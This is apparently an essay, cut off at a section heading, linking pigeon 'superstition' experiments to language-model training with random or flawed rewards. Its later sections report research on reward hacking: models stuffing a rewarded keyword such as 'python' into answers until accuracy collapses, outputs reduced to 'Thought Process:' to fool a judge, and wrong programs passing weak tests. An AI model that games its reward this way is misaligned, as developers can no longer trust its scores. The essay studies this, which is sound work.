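Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, recorded when each behaviour occurred between feedings, which Skinner had not done. They gave four pigeons free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging about 8 seconds, for 72 to 137 daily sessions. Two more pigeons had to peck a key for their food. An observer pressed buttons to record 16 kinds of behaviour, which showed what each bird was doing in each second after a feeding.

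The behaviour fell into two classes. *Interim activities*, which included turning, flapping the wings, pecking the floor and moving along the wall that held the feeder, filled the early part of the interval and varied from bird to bird. The *terminal response* began about 6 to 8 seconds after food on the 12-second schedule and usually continued until the next feeding. In all four birds given free food, it eventually became pecking at the feeder wall.

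The terminal response also followed the likelihood of food quite closely. The irregular schedule had no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird still waiting after 13 seconds had no chance of food for several seconds. Two birds pecked slightly less around that time, and one of them briefly went back to turning.

Skinner had probably seen both classes of behaviour without separating them. His hopping bird started hopping 10 to 20 seconds after eating and continued until the next feeding, which makes hopping a terminal response. Staddon and Simmelhag suspect that some of his other birds were showing interim activities, which can be very conspicuous early in training. Chance pairing with food explains interim activities poorly, because they usually stop well before the food arrives.

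### Why shared behaviour counts against luck

Pigeons do some activities more often than others to begin with. If ten activities were equally likely to become the terminal response, four birds would all settle on the same one by chance in only one of 1,000 experiments. But Skinner conceded that regular feeding favours whatever pigeons already tend to do when the food arrives, so accidental reinforcement could explain why all the birds pecked if they had all been pecking from the start.

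For the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder, and they were most often doing this when food arrived. According to Skinner's explanation, each feeding should have strengthened the habit, but pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions without having pecked the wall in any earlier session. Once a bird had started pecking, it never changed to another terminal response during the remaining 45 to 140 sessions.

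The birds that had to peck for their food showed much the same sequence of activities as the others. Staddon and Simmelhag suggest that the requirement may largely have determined where the birds pecked, rather than how or how often.

They considered a Pavlovian explanation for the pecking. Food makes a pigeon peck. If food comes at regular times, the time since the last feeding becomes a signal for it, and the signal comes to produce pecking too, much as a metronome made Pavlov's dog salivate. Psychologists call this *stimulus substitution*, because the signal takes over the effect of the food. (In the related effect of autoshaping, pigeons come to peck a lighted key that regularly precedes food.)

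Staddon and Simmelhag thought that substitution described most of their results but could not fully explain them. One bird's stable terminal response had been to keep its head in the feeder, until they changed its schedule. Other laboratories had found that free food could produce lasting habits other than pecking. It was also unclear why a bird responding to the passage of time would aim its pecks at a wall.

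### Pigeons that hardly pecked

Timberlake and Lucas, in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), tried to find out why the two earlier experiments disagreed. They first gave four pigeons food for 5 seconds every 15 seconds in a chamber large enough to show where the birds chose to go. After eating, the birds often circled away from the feeder, then returned to the wall that held it. There they bobbed their heads, swung their necks, stepped from side to side, bumped the wall with their breasts and scratched it with their feet. This *wall-directed behaviour* appeared within the first two sessions, and none of the birds pecked the wall.

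Skinner's list includes several parts of this pattern, such as the pendulum swing and the sideways hop. Nearly all the birds in the new experiment shared most of the movements, though some scratched more and others swung their necks more. An observer who described each bird by its most striking movement could have counted several habits instead of one pattern with variations. Timberlake and Lucas suspect that Skinner's interest in chance reinforcement led him to do something like this.

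They then tested whether chance pairing with food could maintain a habit that was already frequent. They taught two new birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, and spaced out the rewards until they were about 15 seconds apart. Then they kept the same timing but delivered the food regardless of what the birds did. The pecking and turning declined quickly as wall-directed behaviour took over, even though such frequent habits should often have coincided with the food and so been reinforced. The observer who recorded this did not know which bird had learned what. The earlier training still had some effect, as the birds that had learned to turn moved around in more varied ways.

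Another experiment repeated Skinner's test of restarting the food after extinction. After 12 sessions without food, four experienced birds stood almost motionless. When free food returned, they went back to their wall-directed behaviour. None picked up an unrelated habit the way Skinner's hopping bird had.

The researchers also made food depend on behaviour for four experienced birds, feeding each one as soon as it had stayed close to the feeder for three seconds. If weak, accidental pairings with food had been maintaining this behaviour, a reliable link should have strengthened it considerably. But three of the birds spent a slightly smaller share of their time near the feeder, because they still walked away after each feeding and the feedings now came more often. When the researchers kept the number of feedings constant, the share showed no consistent change.

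Four untrained birds faced the opposite rule and lost their food if they stayed near the feeder. All four still developed wall-directed behaviour at first, and one continued even though it lost food. The other three did less of it over time and instead stood still to one side or circled, as birds given free food also do. The rule changed how often each behaviour occurred but did not create a new one.

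### Feeding behaviour that food sets off

Timberlake and Lucas concluded that food delivered at regular intervals evokes parts of a pigeon's natural feeding behaviour, and that the surroundings influence which parts appear. Pigeons that feed on the ground often eat briefly in one place, then walk on to look for more seeds nearby. Circling away from the feeder looks like the same search in a cramped space.

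To test this, Timberlake and Lucas moved the feeder to a hole in the middle of the floor. Two of the four birds then spent most of the interval walking around the centre with their heads down, like pigeons looking for scattered grain. The other two combined circling with stepping and bobbing at a side wall. The purpose of the wall-directed behaviour is less clear. It resembles how young pigeons beg for food, but the researchers did not claim to have settled the question.

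They had more trouble explaining why Staddon and Simmelhag's birds pecked so much. Shortening each feeding to two seconds, as in the 1971 experiment, made no difference. One of four White King pigeons pecked persistently, and pecked more when food came every 9 seconds. Over 50 sessions of training, two of four White Carneaux pigeons started pecking, one around session 20 and the other around session 45. Breed can't explain the whole difference, because the four birds given free food in the 1971 experiment were also White Carneaux. Longer training and shorter intervals probably contributed.

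Strict stimulus substitution explains little of what these birds did, since a pigeon doesn't react to grain by bumping into a wall. But *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* explains that psychologists no longer regard Pavlovian learning mainly as substitution, and that animals often approach and handle signals for food. Pavlovian learning in this broader sense may be how regular feedings come to evoke searching and waiting, so the explanations based on Pavlov and on feeding behaviour now overlap considerably.

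Comparisons between species also support the feeding explanation. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, describe a study in which ring-necked doves given free food behaved much like pigeons, while chickens did almost nothing but scratch and peck the floor, as their wild relatives do when foraging. An animal's response to free food thus depends heavily on its prior tendencies. The explanation's weakness is that a pigeon's feeding behaviour includes so many movements that a researcher can match almost any habit to one of them afterwards. Predictions made in advance, such as the effect of moving the feeder to the floor, are therefore better evidence.

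Skinner's loop might still play a smaller part if food first evokes a behaviour and chance pairings then maintain it. In that case, birds should behave alike at first and gradually diverge as chance pairings reinforce different movements in different birds. Timberlake and Lucas had the opposite impression, that behaviour varied more at the start and then settled into the common pattern, but they did not measure this precisely.

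### Can accidental rewards keep an old habit going?

Chance pairing has better support as an explanation of why a habit continues after a real contingency has established it. *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2023) cites experiments in which three earned rewards seemed enough to keep an animal responding after the food stopped depending on its responses.

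The effect seems fragile. Trained pecking disappeared quickly in Timberlake and Lucas's experiment, and Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that in many other studies pecking fell, often to almost nothing, once food no longer depended on it. In some of the experiments where pecking continued, coloured lights could have evoked it without accidental reinforcement. In one study of college students, three of nine temporarily responded more when rewards did not depend on their responses, but the increase did not recur when the researchers repeated the condition.

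Therapists have inadvertently tested the same idea. If attention from others has been reinforcing a person's self-injury, for example, a therapist may provide attention on a timer instead. Some of it will arrive just after the person self-injures, so chance pairings could in principle sustain the behaviour. Ingvarsson and Fernandez find that rewards given on a timer usually reduce such behaviour substantially. Therapists have rarely reported accidental reinforcement, and when they did, it reversed quickly once they withheld the scheduled reward for a few seconds after the problem behaviour.

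Skinner wrote that his pigeons behaved as if their actions caused the food. Gomes-Ng and colleagues tested whether pigeons can tell when they have caused something. Six birds pecked a lighted key, and either a peck or a timer then produced a result, which was food in some conditions and the light going off in others. The birds reported whether they had caused the result by choosing one of two side keys. They were fairly accurate about the light but close to chance about food. Their mistakes came from favouring the right-hand key, not from a general tendency to assume that they had earned their food. Because they judged the cause of food so poorly, accidental reinforcement remains possible.

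### The present dispute

The two sides now agree that free food doesn't strengthen just any movement it happens to follow. They disagree about whether closeness in time to food is enough to reinforce the activities that food evokes.

*Predictable Peckers*, a letter to the psychology magazine the Observer, argues that food arriving soon after a response is not enough to reinforce it. It cites experiments in which animals stopped responding reliably when free rewards made food equally likely with or without a response. Food still followed the response as often as before, but the contingency had fallen to zero. This argument is not decisive, because the free food also arrives close to whatever else the animal is doing and could strengthen activities that compete with the response.

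López-Tolsa and Pellón (2025), in *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior*, argue that closeness in time between behavior and food is important. In their view, food reinforces all the activities that precede it, but its effect weakens exponentially as the delay between activity and food grows. They say different individuals show similar sequences because evolution has given animals a preferred order for these activities.

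Much of their evidence comes from rats that drink large amounts of water between food pellets without being thirsty, a common interim activity. They gave some of these rats a pellet every 30 seconds. Early in training, the rats that received 60 pellets a session typically took their first lick 22 seconds after a pellet, or 8 seconds before the next one. Later in training, they started drinking after about 10 seconds. López-Tolsa and Pellón suggest that food first reinforces drinking that happens close to it, and that checking the feeder then pushes drinking earlier in the interval. The group had only five rats, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

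Closeness in time also has less effect than a real contingency between behavior and reward. In another experiment, rats received a pellet every 90 seconds but could shorten the wait to 30 seconds by licking a water spout. Each had a partner that received pellets at the same moments whatever it did. Schulz later used the same kind of pairing with language models. Both groups drank early in the interval between pellets, but the rats that could get food sooner by licking licked about four times as much as their partners.

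## Language models trained on rewards unrelated to their answers

Skinner fed his pigeons on a timer, whatever they were doing. The closest equivalent in language model training is to assign rewards at random. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They sampled 16 responses to each training problem and gave each response a 50% chance of a reward of 1, whether or not its answer was correct. After 300 steps of GRPO, the model's score on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 points, from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

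The model eventually gained 15 to 20 points whether each response had a 70%, 30% or even 0.1% chance of a reward, although at 0.1% fewer than 2% of the groups contained any reward. When no response earned a reward, the model didn't change. But Llama models and OLMo2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from random rewards or got worse.

### A habit the model already had

Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers. It couldn't run the code, so it also wrote the output it predicted. It was right 61% of the time when it used code and 28% when it didn't. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about 10 points, or roughly half the gain.

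The other models had no such habit for training to strengthen. OLMo2-7B never wrote code for these problems. A fine-tuned version wrote code 98% of the time, but its answers were correct less often when it used code (21%) than when it didn't (40%).

Much of Qwen's improvement was possible without training. When Shao and colleagues made the model start each answer with a statement that it would use Python, its score rose to 64.4%. When they put meaningless Latin placeholder text in the prompt, it rose to 68.8%, nearly as high as after training with random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that much of the apparent gain disappears if the untrained model gets the problems without the official chat formatting. Random rewards seem largely to have brought out an existing ability that the standard test prompt did not reveal. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write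 that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Why lucky rewards should cancel out

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation close to Skinner's. The model produces its most likely responses most often, so those responses receive most of the chance rewards, which could make them even more likely.

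Shao and colleagues point out a problem with this argument. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so frequent responses get most of the penalties too. Suppose 12 of 16 responses contain code and half of all responses earn a reward. On average, 6 of those 12 get a positive advantage and 6 get a negative one, so their effects cancel.

They won't cancel exactly in every run. Take a model with two possible responses and a single weight that sets the log-odds between them, and give each sampled response an advantage of +1 or −1 at random. The expected change in the log-odds is zero, but the typical size of a change is

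α × √(p(1 − p))

where α is the step size and p is the probability of one of the responses. This is 0.5α when the two are equally likely and only 0.1α when one has a probability of 99%. Luck can therefore carry the model to one response, where it may stay for a long time because the updates have become so small. If the model starts with even odds, a second copy is just as likely to end up with the other response. Skinner likewise expected different pigeons to develop different habits. Luck of this kind can't explain why Shao and colleagues' runs kept moving in the same direction, towards more code.

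### How clipping could favour likely answers

Their explanation is a safety feature of GRPO called *clipping*. The software usually samples a large batch of responses and then makes several updates from it (eight in these experiments). By the later updates, the model is no longer the version that wrote the responses. For each token, the algorithm therefore tracks

ratio = current probability / probability when the model wrote the response

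Clipping limits how far one batch can move this ratio. With a limit of 20%, the algorithm ignores a token with a positive advantage once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below 0.8. It still applies updates that would bring the ratio back towards 1.

When rewards are random, updates that raise a token's probability and updates that lower it cancel on average, as long as the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the start of the batch is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, clipping removes the updates that would raise the probability further, and below 0.8, it removes those that would lower it further. Clipping therefore tends to move probabilities back toward their values at the start of the batch.

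Clipping acts unevenly on tokens that were already likely. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to cross the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping never pulls it down, but clipping does pull it back up if it falls below 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.02 crosses the limits at 0.024 and 0.016, so clipping restrains it in both directions. Over many batches, this could make likely tokens more likely and rare tokens less likely, even though the rewards contain no information.

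To test this, Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, or changed the batch sizes so that each batch produced only one update and no ratio could reach the limit. The average gain disappeared. But some runs without clipping still improved a great deal, apparently by chance. The runs with changed batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, so they are a weaker test.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model with nearly the same settings and got the opposite result. The model's score often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens and calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

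The calculation is less decisive than it seems, because the ordinary part of each update is random and tends to cancel out over time, while small consistent pushes add up. With a ratio of 17, if all the clipping corrections pointed the same way, their total would match that of the ordinary part after about 17 × 17 = 289 updates. The conflicting training runs are a bigger problem for the clipping explanation, because removing clipping should not have helped if it were the main cause.

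### Strong models and memorised problems

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to a model that is already good at the task. If n of G responses are right, random rewards reduce the total advantage of the right responses by n(G − n)/G units on average, before any division by the standard deviation. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 units if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are right.

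In their experiments, a Llama model trained on the output of a stronger model went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before its training became unstable and its score collapsed. It also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen mathematics model did not improve nearly as much. These results fit the idea that strength matters, but the formula only explains why a strong model would lose less. It can't explain an improvement, because the average loss it gives is exactly the advantage that the right responses would have received from correct rewards. That leaves nothing to raise accuracy, so the improvement must have some other cause.

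Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. On a set of problems published after the model, it completed none exactly and answered 2% correctly.

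They then trained the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, but random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. This fits Shao and colleagues' own finding that most of the benefit of random rewards disappeared on a 2025 competition whose problems were newer than the models.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches a Qwen model for the layers that switch it towards memorised answers. But it treats every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of what it would need to show to support the contamination explanation.

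Contamination is a good reason to distrust the size of the gain on MATH-500. But it doesn't explain how random rewards would lead a model to produce memorised answers, and it can't explain gains on problems that weren't in the training data.

### The same responses and rewards, but different models

Such gains do occur. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic arithmetic word problems and saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its original training. It compared a version from the end of general pretraining with one that had a little more training, on 5 billion tokens of higher-quality and task-focused text.

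Each version wrote a set of responses, and the researchers assigned the rewards at random. They then trained both versions on each set, so both learned from the same responses with the same rewards.

| Version that wrote the responses | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain over 16 runs | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
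| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets. Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on how many right and wrong responses happen to earn rewards. Those numbers were the same for both models, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

The results in the table also depend heavily on luck. When the later version trained on responses written by the weaker model, one run rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. When it trained on its own fresh responses instead, four of eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5% and produced most of the average gain of 26.8 points. The effect also did not grow steadily with further training. Across twelve later versions, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the 26.8-point gain, and it exceeded 10 points in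 only three.

Another experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens, leaving no problem to solve. In one condition, the prompt still included an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. With that instruction, a model's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without it, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

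The instruction probably prompted the model's usual way of answering mathematics problems, and some runs happened to make that method more reliable. The model can't have learned arithmetic from gibberish. Mao and colleagues accept that the gains may come from a better way of producing answers rather than deeper mathematical knowledge.

The range of prompts may matter too. Clay and colleagues report that random rewards can help within a subject when training uses a narrow set of prompts and the model is already likely to answer correctly. With a broad set, random rewards made the model's output less predictable and damaged its abilities. But the narrow sets had 100 prompts and the broad sets had 10,000, so some of the difference may come from repeating the same 100 prompts.

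### Identical copies with and without control

These experiments show how random rewards affect a model's current behavior, while Schulz's pairs of identical copies show how they affect its later learning. He took this *yoked* design, in which only one of two subjects controls the outcomes that both receive, from a 1967 experiment by the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier. Pairs of dogs received identical electric shocks, which only one dog in each pair could end, by pressing a panel with its head. A day later, each dog could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to end the earlier shocks learned this as well as dogs that had never been shocked, but most of their partners did not.

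Seligman and Maier called this *learned helplessness*, because the partners seemed to have learned that nothing they did mattered. In 2016 they reversed the explanation, arguing that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock and that the dogs with control had learned to overcome it.

In 1964, Russell Church identified a weakness in using this design with animals. The two animals differ, and the outcomes always fit the behaviour of the animal in control more closely than the other's. Using identical copies of a language model removes this problem.

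In Schulz's first experiment, the copies of Qwen3-0.6B had already learned to answer B and then A in the text game. The copy with control now earned a reward 90% of the time for this sequence and 10% of the time for any other. Starting with B subtracted 0.2 from either copy's reward, to represent the effort of pressing the panel.

The later task was a new version of the game with different letters. The copies with control improved by 4.02 points more on average than their twins. They learned faster even when the new game rewarded a sequence that had not been the target before, so they weren't simply repeating an old answer. Their twins caught up within 16 updates, so control affected the speed of learning but not the final result. The advantage was 3.02 points when Schulz repeated the experiment from eight other starting models, and 3.90 points with a model about three times as large.

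The copies with control improved by 3.81 points more than copies that had received no rewards in the first game. The twins improved by only 0.56 points more than the copies without rewards, a difference that could be due to chance. The twins were unlike the yoked dogs, whose uncontrollable shocks left them worse off than dogs that had received no shocks. The result is closer to the 2016 account, although that account relies on a stress response that a language model doesn't have.

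Control might have helped only because it made the copies practise one sequence consistently. When Schulz trained further copies to imitate those answers without individual rewards, they gained 3.35 of the 3.81 points. His second experiment, with 16 pairs, used prepared answers to remove this difference. For one copy in each pair, the rewards always followed the sequence B then A, and for the other they followed games chosen at random. Both copies then learned a task with three options and three steps. The copies whose rewards had followed a rule again improved more in every pair, by an average of 8.67 points.

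In the second experiment, rewards that followed a rule strengthened the same sequence at every update, while random rewards strengthened different sequences, and Schulz notes that this consistency may explain the whole effect. The copies trained on rule-based rewards also started the new task 2.92 points ahead, which could have sped up their improvement. The models were small and only some of their weights were trained, so the effect may not carry over to a full-sized model. Schulz suggests that partly random verifier errors could slow later learning too, but he tested only rewards that always depended on the answers and rewards that never did.

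### Luck or repertoire

Schulz's first experiment also tests whether accidental rewards can keep an old habit going. The twins had learned to answer B and then A, and nearly 90% of their games ended in a reward because their partners did so well. Yet they gave that sequence in only 15% of their games, and in 58% they answered A twice, which avoided the cost. Closeness between an answer and a reward was therefore not enough to preserve the habit.

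This happened because the update rule compared each game with the other seven in its batch. Other answers earned rewards just as often, so on average the model could learn only from the cost. Psychologists still disagree about whether food can reinforce a pigeon's behaviour just by arriving soon afterwards, but in this kind of training, subtracting the baseline makes the average update depend on contingency.

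The evidence is therefore closer to Timberlake and Lucas's finding that free food brings out behaviour pigeons already have, and it fits Skinner's account poorly. Random rewards strengthened the use of code in a model that already used it well, and they helped a later version of OLMo-2 far more than an earlier one trained on the same responses. Chance can still decide whether a particular run improves at all, but what the model can improve at depends mainly on its prior and the prompts.

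However, only the outcome is similar. Food itself triggers a pigeon's searching and pecking, while a language model in this kind of training never encounters its reward. The prompt brings out the model's existing behaviour, and the random updates disturb it. Researchers still can't explain why these disturbances sometimes improve the answers, because clipping, contamination and model strength each fail to account for at least one experiment.

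## Goblins and keywords: habits that a reward favours by mistake

Sometimes a trained model has an odd habit because the reward favours it and the developer hasn't noticed, rather than because of luck or the model's prior. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such case, in which the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

### The Nerdy personality

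After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming. A bigger increase came with GPT-5.4, and the goblin mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Its system prompt (text that the developer puts before the conversation) described the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

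A prompt like that encourages whimsy, which by itself explains some of the goblin mentions. To see whether training had added more, OpenAI compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" that its models had written during reinforcement learning with other responses to the same task. One reward, meant to promote the Nerdy style, tended to score the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

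OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as creature words became more common with the prompt, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. This would happen if training raised the log-odds of "goblin" by about the same amount under every prompt. Suppose the word appeared at first in 10% of Nerdy responses and 0.13% of others (invented rates). Adding 0.7 to the log-odds would raise these rates to about 18% and 0.26%.

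The habit then got into the training data. Developers often reuse a model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone knew the cause, and the model mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI added an instruction not to talk about such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

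### Why this isn't superstition

The goblins appear to have raised the score. This is an *unintended contingency*, a real link between the reward and a feature of a response that the designer did not mean to reward. It differs from the superstition of Skinner's pigeons, whose habits, such as turning in circles, looked just as pointless but had no effect on the reward, because the food came on a timer.

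The link between a habit and the reward doesn't need to be strong. If two of four equally good responses mention a goblin, and mentioning one adds 0.1 to a response's score, the rewards might be 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as if two of the responses had been right and two wrong.

Thorndike's law of effect explains these habits without a special theory of superstition, because the reward is strengthening a behaviour its designers didn't intend it to. Unlike luck, an unintended link between a habit and the reward pushes every training run towards the same habit. The learner's prior tendencies can do that too, as in Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons, so a better way to find the cause is to remove the link and see whether the habit still develops.

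### What OpenAI did not measure

OpenAI doesn't report such a test. Mentions of goblins dropped when it retired the Nerdy personality, but this removed only the prompt and left the effects of the training in place. OpenAI also doesn't report the absolute frequency of goblins or how much higher the responses with them scored. Responses with creatures may have been more playful in general, so the reward could have favoured playfulness rather than the word itself. Replacing only the creature in each response and scoring it again would help to show which one the reward favoured.

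*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a causal test of how a judge's preference passes to a model. Two judges with different preferences scored every response. The researchers split a judge's score into the average of the two scores and a remainder that reflected the difference between the judges. Training on the full score passed the judge's preference to the model, but training on the average alone did not, even though the remainder made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance.

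It is also unclear how much of the spread came directly from the reward and how much from reusing old responses. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to mention goblins, using supervised examples instead of rewards. After training under special system prompts, the model mentioned goblins in 63.8% of its answers under the same prompt and 0.4% under others. But when the model was first trained with no system prompt, mentions under other prompts reached 46.4% after that stage, then rose to 68.0% with further training under the special prompts.

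A habit can stay limited to the prompt it was learned with, but earlier training under ordinary conditions makes it easier for later training to spread the habit. If OpenAI's reused examples put goblins into ordinary conversations, they may have made the goblin habit easier to spread too. This is only a guess, since training by reward could spread a habit differently.

### "Certainly" and "python"

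A stray goblin is mostly an annoyance, but a reward that favours an unintended habit can also ruin a model's answers. Egashira and colleagues created several such rewards on purpose in their arithmetic experiments, where they also tested random errors and a keyword that was rewarded only half the time. In the main version, the verifier rewarded every right answer and also every response containing a chosen keyword. The table shows the share of new problems each model solved.

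| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct verifier | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Also rewards "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Also rewards "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

A model could have got the full reward by adding either word to an otherwise normal answer. With "Certainly", the models more or less did this, opening with the word and then working through the sum properly. Their accuracy rose for a while before levelling off. Once nearly every response contains the keyword, nearly all of them score 1 and the model has little left to learn from.

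With "python", accuracy collapsed because the models adopted the behaviour that usually goes with the word and wrote imitation code with made-up output. Egashira and colleagues found the same plateau and collapse with a 32-billion-parameter model, and when they repeated the main experiments with three random seeds.

### Conditional advantage

To explain the difference, the researchers defined the *conditional advantage* of a feature t, which measures whether responses with that feature tend to be better or worse than the others:

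C(t) = average of A*(y) over all responses y that contain t

Here A*(y) is the advantage that response y would get from a correct verifier. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a problem and two are right. A correct verifier would give each right response an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If a phrase appears in both right responses and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58) / 3 = +0.96. If it appears in three wrong responses and no right ones, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

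Suppose the verifier also rewards the phrase. In the first case, three responses score 1 and get an advantage of +1.29 each. Two of them are right, so the update still mostly favours good answers. In the second case, five responses score 1 and get +0.77 each. Three of them are wrong, so the update favours more bad answers than good ones.

Because of that count, the phrase's initial frequency matters too. Egashira and colleagues tested this with 51 three-word phrases, training OLMo3-7B once with each as the keyword. They report four examples in detail.

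| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Both phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, even the rare one, because it became more common along with the right answers. The other two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage as each other but opposite outcomes. "Let me verify" was rare, and the model learned to solve the problems without it. "Reason step by" was about twice as common and came from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

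A likely reason is that right answers and keyword responses compete. Both always earn the full reward, so whichever is common enough at the start can take over before the other becomes common. But with only one run per phrase, and such different behaviours from each phrase, the four examples can't show exactly how the two factors combine.

Both factors depend on the model as well as the word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that improved with random rewards, was right more often when it wrote code, so a reward for code should harm it less. When Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it never wrote "python", so it never triggered the loophole and learned as it would have with a correct verifier.

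The verifier's initial error rate is a poor guide to how well the models will do. In another experiment, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, and the models' accuracy reached a plateau. The researchers then halved the accepted range, so that wrong answers passed only if they were on one side of the right one. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, yet the models did worse, probably because it pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low.

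Wrongly withholding a reward is usually less dangerous than wrongly giving one, even when the mistake is systematic. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words, which got them past the language detector for unclear reasons. Both models still had to solve the sum to get a reward, so their accuracy improved, but later than usual.

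### Using a correct verifier now and then

A correct verifier may be too slow or expensive to use all the time, so Egashira and colleagues tried alternating it with the flawed one. Using the correct verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough to delay learning instead of letting it plateau. With "python", the model still collapsed, though more slowly, and they had to use the correct verifier on every second step to prevent the collapse.

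Even then, the keyword usually stayed. The models learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and a correct verifier still rewards a right answer that contains "python". Once every response includes the keyword, the flawed verifier gives them all the same score, so only the correct verifier still affects training. Accuracy recovers but the habit remains, so a developer who objects to the habit itself, as OpenAI did with the goblins, has to stop rewarding it.

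### A leaky test suite that did little harm

These keywords were artificial, and real verifier errors vary widely in how easily a model can exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that could be fooled by phrases that sound like the start of an argument. After a model trained with this judge, 94% of its outputs were "Thought Process:".

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used 250 simple Python problems from MBPP, a public collection with about three tests per problem. Some wrong programs pass all of them. A later project, MBPP+, added around a hundred tests per problem. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps, using the original tests to reward some copies and only the added tests to reward others, and repeated this with five random seeds.

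The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the stricter tests. But on 292 problems held back for evaluation, the models trained with the stricter tests were only 0.20 points ahead, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on that gap. The extra reward brought no measurable gain in ability and did little damage.

Some of the extra reward was deserved. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests in training but failed the extra ones, and found that about 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the extra tests, different conventions or time limits.

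The model did not learn to exploit the weak tests because their errors differ from problem to problem, so no single trick, like the keyword "python", would work everywhere. Also, when right and wrong programs both passed, they got the same advantage, so nothing favoured the wrong ones. But in about 12% of the groups with any passing program, every program that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, so all the positive advantage went to suspect programs. Even so, the suspect programs' share of the rewarded programs did not grow during training, or over 800 steps in two other small models. The untrained models already made the same kinds of error. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still find something to exploit.

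### Checking for unintended contingencies

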